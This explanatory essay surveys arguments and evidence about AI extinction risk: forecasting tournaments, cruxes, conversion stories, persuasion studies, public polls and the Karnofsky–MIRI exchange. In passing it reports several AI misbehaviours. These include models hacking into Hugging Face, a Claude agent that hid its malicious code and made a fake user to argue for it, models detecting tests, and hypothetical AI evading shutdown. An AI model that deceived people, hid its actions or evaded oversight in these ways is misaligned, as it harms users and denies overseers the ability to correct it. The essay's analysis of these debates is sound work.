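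The effective altruism movement isn't entirely on one side of the AI race. Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which helped build the industry that Trump wants to speed up.

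## Do long, structured exchanges bring opponents together?

People who dismiss their opponents as doomers or deniers can avoid listening to their replies. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice offered people money to listen to the other side, then measured their views and found that they had hardly changed.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had an incentive to persuade each other.

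Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the institute scored people on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This may be weaker support for the optimists than it appears. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

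| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AI can replace human labor by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AI can replace human labor by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a post-tournament survey that only some participants answered. In the second row the experts' estimate is eight times the superforecasters', but in the last row it is only slightly more than double. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when dangerous AI will arrive. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing catastrophes.

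Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, "neither side materially moved the other's views". They suggest that participants sought evidence for what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

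This is fairly weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The superforecasters had just as little to fear from being wrong about 2100.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. By the time he wrote this, the institute had run a second project that could test his suspicion, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to locate or test their disagreement.

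The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended people for the concerned group. This possible source of bias matters less because the concerned group did not win the argument.

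The choice of skeptics matters more. They had already spent months in a tournament designed to persuade them and had come out unconvinced, so the project probably found less persuasion than it would have among people who had never thought about the subject.

The organizers gave the two sides many opportunities to reach agreement. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. All participants debated on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

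| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it's hard to say they moved in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited the response from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more likely.

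Only one of the six gave a reason that looks much like losing an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which mainly changed how they classified the risk.

The categories matter because the project defined catastrophe narrowly. It meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. An AI that ruled eight billion people forever would not count. But the definition doesn't explain the disagreement, since the groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%.

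Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have done somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had tested their theories by running studies together, which nobody can do for predictions about the year 2100.

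### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, and the first was that the two sides had not understood each other. They asked participants to give the three best arguments for each side, then compared the arguments people gave for their opponents' side with those the opponents gave for their own.

The summaries matched well. Both groups wrote that, according to the skeptics, extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both wrote that, according to the concerned group, AI is improving fast, alignment is hard, and competition makes companies careless. Blake, a skeptic, even got into character enough to complain about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". (All the participants' names are aliases.)

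A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The concerned group's list begins with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which is Nate Soares's reply to people who multiply the probabilities of the steps to doom. The skeptics understood nearly everything else, but their version of the list leaves out this argument, which is the reverse of their own favorite argument. They also put more weight than the concerned group did on the idea that a terrible danger deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

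I doubt this one omission explains why forecasts stayed 20 points apart. Misunderstandings probably account for some of the disagreement, but eight weeks of summarizing each other's positions should have cleared up most of the misunderstandings.

### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising.

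A good crux has to be uncertain, and the answer has to matter. The size of the change you should expect in your own belief is:

*chance of yes × change if yes + chance of no × change if no*

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate rises by 8 points to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls by 4.3 points to 15.7%. The expected change is:

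*0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points*

This counts only the size of each change. If you also count the direction, the rise and the fall cancel out. They should, because someone who expects to become more worried ought to be more worried now.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a logarithmic version of this score because going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a risk, while going from 15% to 18% raises it by only a fifth. On that scale, Alice would learn about 2% as much from the answer to the question as from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, which is typical of the concerned group's best cruxes. A question about whether a cyberattack would kill or injure a hundred people scored zero for Eve, a skeptic in the institute's data, whose estimate of the risk would stay at 3% either way.

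The table shows each group's median answers for some of the cruxes.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / skeptics) | Catastrophe risk if yes (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
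| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Optimists and pessimists constantly argue about economic growth, but it made no difference to how likely the median person in either group thought catastrophe was. Neither did AI writing academic articles and hit apps, or a law requiring tests before release. Ten of the 22 participants thought a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that very powerful AI had arrived.

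The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would ignore it if alignment researchers changed their minds, so a question about that would probably push the groups further apart. Gus, a skeptic, said that if those researchers couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. This isn't necessarily tribal, because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, it suggests they have seen new evidence, which you may expect to convince you too.

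### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The crux about METR, the evaluation group, was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. When Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs by how much this crux would help, Blake and Yael were the middle pair. Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

| Does METR find these abilities? | Chance | Blake | Yael | Gap |
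|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The chance of a yes is a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. The gap they should expect afterward is:

*0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points*

So the best crux shrinks their disagreement by one point, or a little under 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35% because they measure disagreement on their logarithmic scale.)

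If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly does, so they end up further apart. They are likely to get closer only because METR probably won't find those abilities, and Yael would then worry a little less. The same crux would help some pairs much more, closing 23% of the gap between Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, who started at 30%.

A low starting estimate limits how far anyone can expect it to rise. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. There are also 70 years between 2030 and 2100. The organizers asked about one crux at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would change people's estimates. Adding up the percentages wouldn't work, because if METR finds these abilities, other alarming developments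 are also more likely.

Skeptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Gus complained of risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". The skeptics' estimates partly support this. The METR finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%, which is still below the lowest initial estimate in the concerned group, 4%.

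James, another skeptic, gave three reasons for staying calm about METR's finding: the AI might barely have the abilities, it might never use them to hurt anyone, and people would respond by working harder on guardrails. Some of the concerned group partly agreed, and said they would become *less* worried because the finding would show that the tests worked. These answers should discourage pessimists who hope that one frightening demonstration will win over the skeptics.

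Most of the cruxes don't resolve until 2030, but events have already partly settled one of them. It resolves yes if a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after the system shows "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's models did such hacking when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the outcome now depends on whether OpenAI tried to disable or destroy them, rather than fixing them and carrying on. The median skeptic gave a yes only a 5% chance, but would put the chance of catastrophe no higher than 0.2% even if the crux resolved that way.

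The question about alignment researchers looks less likely to resolve yes. Paul Christiano is one of the five, and in September 2026 he was warning that an irreversible loss of control could come very soon.

Some resolutions will probably start new arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that one criterion was much harder than the others listed with it, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

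### Agreement about the year 3000

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the longer term. Both, however, expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. So these skeptics weren't counting on AI progress to stall.

But the skeptics thought AI would take far longer to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three skeptics said it would never happen. The skeptics expected slow progress on robots and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

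The organizers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world where people rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

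(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics 30%. The groups agree more partly because the question covers a wider set of outcomes. For 2100 alone, including those outcomes cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to 5 but widens the gap in percentage points. Extending the period narrows both the ratio and the gap.

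This odd agreement is of limited use for policy, because a person who expects trouble in 2450 has little reason to support a pause in AI development now. Still, several skeptics were more worried than their label suggests. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Another called both a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies "too damn high" and saw no reason for policy to treat them differently.

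### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

The last explanation was that the two groups think differently about the future in general. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, so the reference class problem came up here too. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which side was making the extraordinary claim.

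Like the podcast study, this suggests that values are not the main divide. The concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics thought such arguments usually turn out wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as an observation, don't claim to have measured it, and don't know why people differ.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side this favors. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only here would look like special pleading. Another suggested that pessimists need longer arguments whatever their taste in reasoning, because skeptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Someone replied that this was probably the explanation, but that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move smart people with good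 track records. The same person suspected pessimists of bias, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%.

The point about track records is the best of these, but superforecasters built their track records on short-term questions. In one large project that tested them, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

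### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI, had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
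| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the correct answers as superforecasters did, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

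Pessimists can reasonably use this to argue that superforecasters' timelines for AI are too long. It is harder to use it to argue that they underestimate the risk of extinction. There were only four questions, and one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could have decided all of them. Across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so picking out the best forecasters doesn't favor either side.

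The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% on the assumption that AI could replace human labor by 2070. That was still a third of what the experts had given without that assumption. By their own estimates, then, the superforecasters should become several times more worried if they turn out to be wrong about the speed of AI, but they wouldn't become pessimists.

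## What has changed people's minds?

The forecasters barely changed their views after months of organized argument, but other people have changed their minds about AI risk a great deal. Several of the best-known, some now more worried and some less, attribute the change to something they saw an AI system do.

### What converts say persuaded them

Geoffrey Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but recent chatbots convinced him that they were much closer. He first went public with his fears in 2023, when he left Google. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people (reported by the journalist Field in *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

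Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a famous book about minds and machines, had expected computers to take a very long time to rival human thought. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he too was shocked, and said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

GPT-4 had the opposite effect on Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studied AI progress. He argued in 2023 that pessimists had expected getting human values into a machine to be hard, and that GPT-4 understood those values well and mostly acted on them when asked. Pessimists replied that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Barnett now has a financial interest in optimism as a co-founder of Mechanize, which sponsored Decker's post. He made this argument before he co-founded the company.

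These reactions are compatible. Hinton and Hofstadter learned that powerful AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and Barnett learned that it might be easier to align. Someone could accept both lessons and end up about as worried as before.

Arguments have also changed minds, mostly among people who study the subject closely. As a doctoral student, Alex Turner proved theorems suggesting that most goals would give an ideal agent a reason to seek power, and pessimists often cited them. He later decided that results about ideal agents revealed little about the networks that companies train. He also rejected the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will come to pursue reward as a goal. By 2024 he was saying that many of the standard arguments that AI would cause extinction were wrong, though he did not conclude that AI was safe. Holden Karnofsky moved in the opposite direction,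 first criticizing the case for AI risk and later becoming one of the most important funders of work on it.

Hinton's change of mind involved an argument too. He had realized that many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, while people have to teach one another slowly, through language. A chatbot's performance may have made him look again at a fact about computers he had known for decades.

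ChatGPT made Yoshua Bengio think that human-level AI could come much sooner than he had expected. He has said that he then thought about what this would mean for his children and grandchild.

Other people's reactions to the danger can also change an estimate. Three of the concerned forecasters became less worried because governments and the public had begun to respond. In 2023 somebody replying to a list of Paul Christiano's estimates said their own p(doom) had risen because two of their most hopeful scenarios had disappeared, one in which AI stalled before reaching human level and another in which humanity handled the risk especially well.

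### Do people know what persuaded them?

Stories like these are weak evidence about what persuades people, partly because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Before 2023, Bengio would presumably have said he was calm because the danger was remote. He now says the main reason was that he needed to believe his work was harmless, and that explanation may also be incomplete.

Several possible causes also tend to arrive together. In the spring of 2023, a researcher could try GPT-4, read the pause letter and hear that Hinton had left Google within about two months. Afterward, it is more respectable to attribute a change of mind to seeing what GPT-4 could do than to the fears of people one admires, even if those fears were the main cause.

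Famous converts are also an unrepresentative sample. The press is more likely to interview a pioneer who turns against his own invention than someone who gradually stops worrying, so counting the converts in the press would make pessimism look more persuasive than it is. Within AI safety circles, by contrast, a convert to optimism may get more attention than the many colleagues who read the same arguments and kept worrying.

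### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano has published enough numbers that readers can tell which part of his view changed. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened three nights of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would run the world, and that anyone would be as powerless to stop them as one person trying to stop the US military.

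He had sounded alarmed before, speaking in 2023 of up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). He then published a breakdown because people kept confusing different kinds of doom. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Much of the difference came from other ways of ruining the future.

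| Christiano's estimate | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, allowing for efforts to prevent it | 22%, with no date | About 10% within a year |
| Takeover without those efforts (2023), or with development at full speed (2026) | About 50%, with no date | "Something like a coin flip" within three years |
| Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | No comparable figure | About 1 in 3 within a year |

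The coin flip was there in 2023. Its conditions were a little different, but the main change is that it now has a deadline. In Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published a week after the first lecture, he said that the risk over the next year would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead without precautions. A rough calculation shows how dangerous he now thinks superintelligence would be if it came that soon:

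*more than 10% ÷ 33% = more than 30%*

That is within the range he gave in 2023. The exact figures deserve little weight, since he said then that his numbers had half a significant figure and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. But they suggest that Christiano was already a pessimist and that he came to think the danger was much closer.

His reasons were mostly demonstrations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to a finding by METR and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In Toronto he also described a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had been evaluating. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person who maintained the code got in its way, the agent hid what it had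 done and created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable.

The mathematics supports his view that AI is improving quickly, and the fake user supports his view that AI may pursue a task in ways that nobody wanted. An optimist can fairly answer that proofs are easy to check and that running the world is not like proving theorems. Christiano argued on the podcast that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could learn from real-world experience well enough to outcompete people, but the mathematical results can't settle whether he is right.

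He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a company's most powerful models or methods, and the company could not then slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. He spoke as a private citizen and acknowledged that few people share his view.

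He expects better grading of models' work to help with alignment for the next few generations of models, although he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### What happens in persuasion experiments?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with conversion stories by asking people's opinions before and after they see an argument. AI Impacts drew up ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, along with some counterarguments. One argument is that AI is like a second intelligent species, another is that AI will act too fast for people to control, and a third relies on expert opinion.

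AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people on arguments about AI risk, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate, and the average increase was 1.3%. One reader of AI Impacts' list of arguments complained that the counterarguments were consistently bad. If so, better ones might have lowered the estimates further.

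The survey also found that people gave different estimates, and changed them by different amounts, depending on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. Because the answer format can affect the result, an average shift of 1.3% is hard to distinguish from no change.

Researchers also surveyed the audience before and after the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026. The event included a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk afterward was 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the study had no comparison group. The question also assumed that AI development would go ahead "unimpeded", so someone could answer 70% and still expect humanity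 to be fine because governments would intervene.

Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, these surveys measured only immediate reactions. Alarm after a lecture can fade within days, so the studies don't show whether anyone changed their mind for good.

Who gives a warning may matter as much as what it says. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious tested ways of persuading Americans to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. When it cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, including a required "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

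### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026 (September 9 in some accounts) that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

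Coxon's post offered testimony more than a new argument. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that senior people toned this down for the press, but that he heard them express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, and that a third Anthropic researcher also went public that night. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

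Coxon explained his decision in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said models were getting harder to monitor just as the pressure to win was growing, and that it was now "just a daily fact" that models detect when they are being tested. He also mentioned the recent cyber incidents at AI companies, but called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

By late September the thread had 173 million views and had set off the backlash that Johnston documented. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving similar warnings for years. The content alone therefore can't explain why this one spread. Coxon had given up money to say it, and a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic immediately agreed with him. He was also writing two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when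 stories about AI agents hacking things were already in the news, and the same post might have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

### Did the public change its mind?

Many Americans already said they feared an AI catastrophe before Coxon resigned. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported one such poll three years earlier. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) uses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted about three months before the resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out about three weeks after the resignation.

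| When | Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | They are somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

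The polls asked different questions, and *The Argument* surveyed only registered voters, so the large difference between the last two rows is not good evidence of a jump in fear. Comparing the polls directly would also imply that fear halved between October and June, for no obvious reason. People can also be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, as most parents are about kidnapping.

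Quinnipiac asked one relevant question in both March and September. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%. Opinion had been getting more negative well before the resignation, and the answers to this question did not become more negative after it. However, the question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

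Attention changed much more clearly. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters had named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which found that after Coxon's thread, AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. He also describes a "preference cascade", in which people say openly what they had kept to themselves because others have started saying it. A cascade can transform a public debate without changing anyone's private opinion, and this explanation fits Coxon's claim that his colleagues were already afraid.

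Even the rise in attention was only partly Coxon's doing. Hubinger's reply was part of the story from the first night, and Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's "HOAX" post followed within about a week. By the time Quinnipiac published its poll, Americans had heard from all of them. A poll that asked the same question every day in September could show how much attention had risen before Amodei's essay appeared, but it couldn't separate Coxon's effect from that of the Hugging Face attack, which had given people a reason to believe him.

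The public also didn't adopt the whole pessimist view. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Over a longer period, concern has grown mainly among liberals. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the conservative share went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The later figures may predate the resignation, so they can't measure its effect, but they match what Engagious found about who listens to AI executives. Trump's post gave conservatives another reason to treat claims of danger as partisan.

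The public is much less divided over regulating AI than over whether it could cause human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Engagious found support for safety policies among people who didn't fear a catastrophe at all. Pessimists therefore may not need to persuade the public to share their fears to get the rules they want, but they may need people to care enough about those rules to base their votes on them.

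## Which disputes changed what researchers work on?

An argument can change what people work on without persuading anyone, because a critic may point out a gap that somebody then tries to fill. But it is easy to mistake coincidence for this kind of influence. AI research has grown so fast since 2012 that some new line of work soon followed almost any dispute.

The best evidence is a researcher or funder saying that a dispute changed what they did, although people can be wrong about their own reasons. A paper that cites the dispute is weaker evidence, since researchers also cite arguments they came across after choosing their topic. The fact that the dispute came before the work is very weak evidence on its own.

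### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, the small organization where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend it and made three main objections:

- *Even a "Friendly" AI would be dangerous.* The institute hoped to work out goals that would make a superintelligence good for people. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, however many experts had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes.
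- *AI could be a tool instead of an agent.* Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to you. An agent would work out the best route and drive you there. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would probably be like Google Maps, which has no reason to trick anyone.
- *The story assumed a sudden jump.* If AI improved gradually, the world might change so much along the way that theories from 2012 would be useless.

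He also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few impressive endorsements, and a thief had taken $118,803 from it in a year when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He and the institute's leaders both rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed with many of the complaints about how it had been run. He said that several recent improvements, such as a donor database and a strategic plan, came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. But he had begun making them in September 2011, before the critique was published, so it can't have caused them.

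Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Suppose an AI recommends a DNA sequence and says it will produce a protein that cures cancer. If nobody can check why it would work, people have to take the advice on faith. If its designers then reward it for explanations that people accept, it may learn to give convincing explanations instead of true ones. He added that plenty of software already acts without human permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders.

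By 2015 Karnofsky had accepted that alignment was a real problem. His *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) gives his reasons, which don't include Yudkowsky's reply. In 2012 he had assumed that some community of experts had strong arguments against the institute but wasn't bothering to make them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the subject and were mostly uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious.

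Karnofsky's view changed most after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He had skimmed it before publication, thought it made much the same case as the institute, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. None of the criticisms Karnofsky saw from AI researchers used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 confirmed his new view. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools.

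By his own account, bystanders' reactions influenced him more than anything his opponents wrote. He did say that the institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, had fixed some of the problems he had criticized.

The wider exchange had more effect than the written replies. Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, was still arguing with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014, when they recorded their discussion in *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). The strongest evidence of the effect comes from Open Philanthropy itself, which later wrote that its informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a priority.

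Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, giving $500,000 with "strong reservations". It had asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work. The reviewers found it "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", about what you might expect from a bright but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it. It also thought that MIRI's way of talking about alignment had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

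Open Philanthropy still increased its grants to MIRI, giving it another $3.75 million over three years in 2017. This was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years. It was also funding safety research at mainstream institutions such as Bengio's institute in Montreal, which received $2.4 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017).

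Karnofsky's prediction about tools was partly right. Early chatbots were a lot like tools, since they gave answers and left people to decide what to do. But companies soon turned the same kind of model into agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky was right that developers wouldn't stop at building AI that gives advice, though this doesn't show that tools would have been as dangerous as agents.

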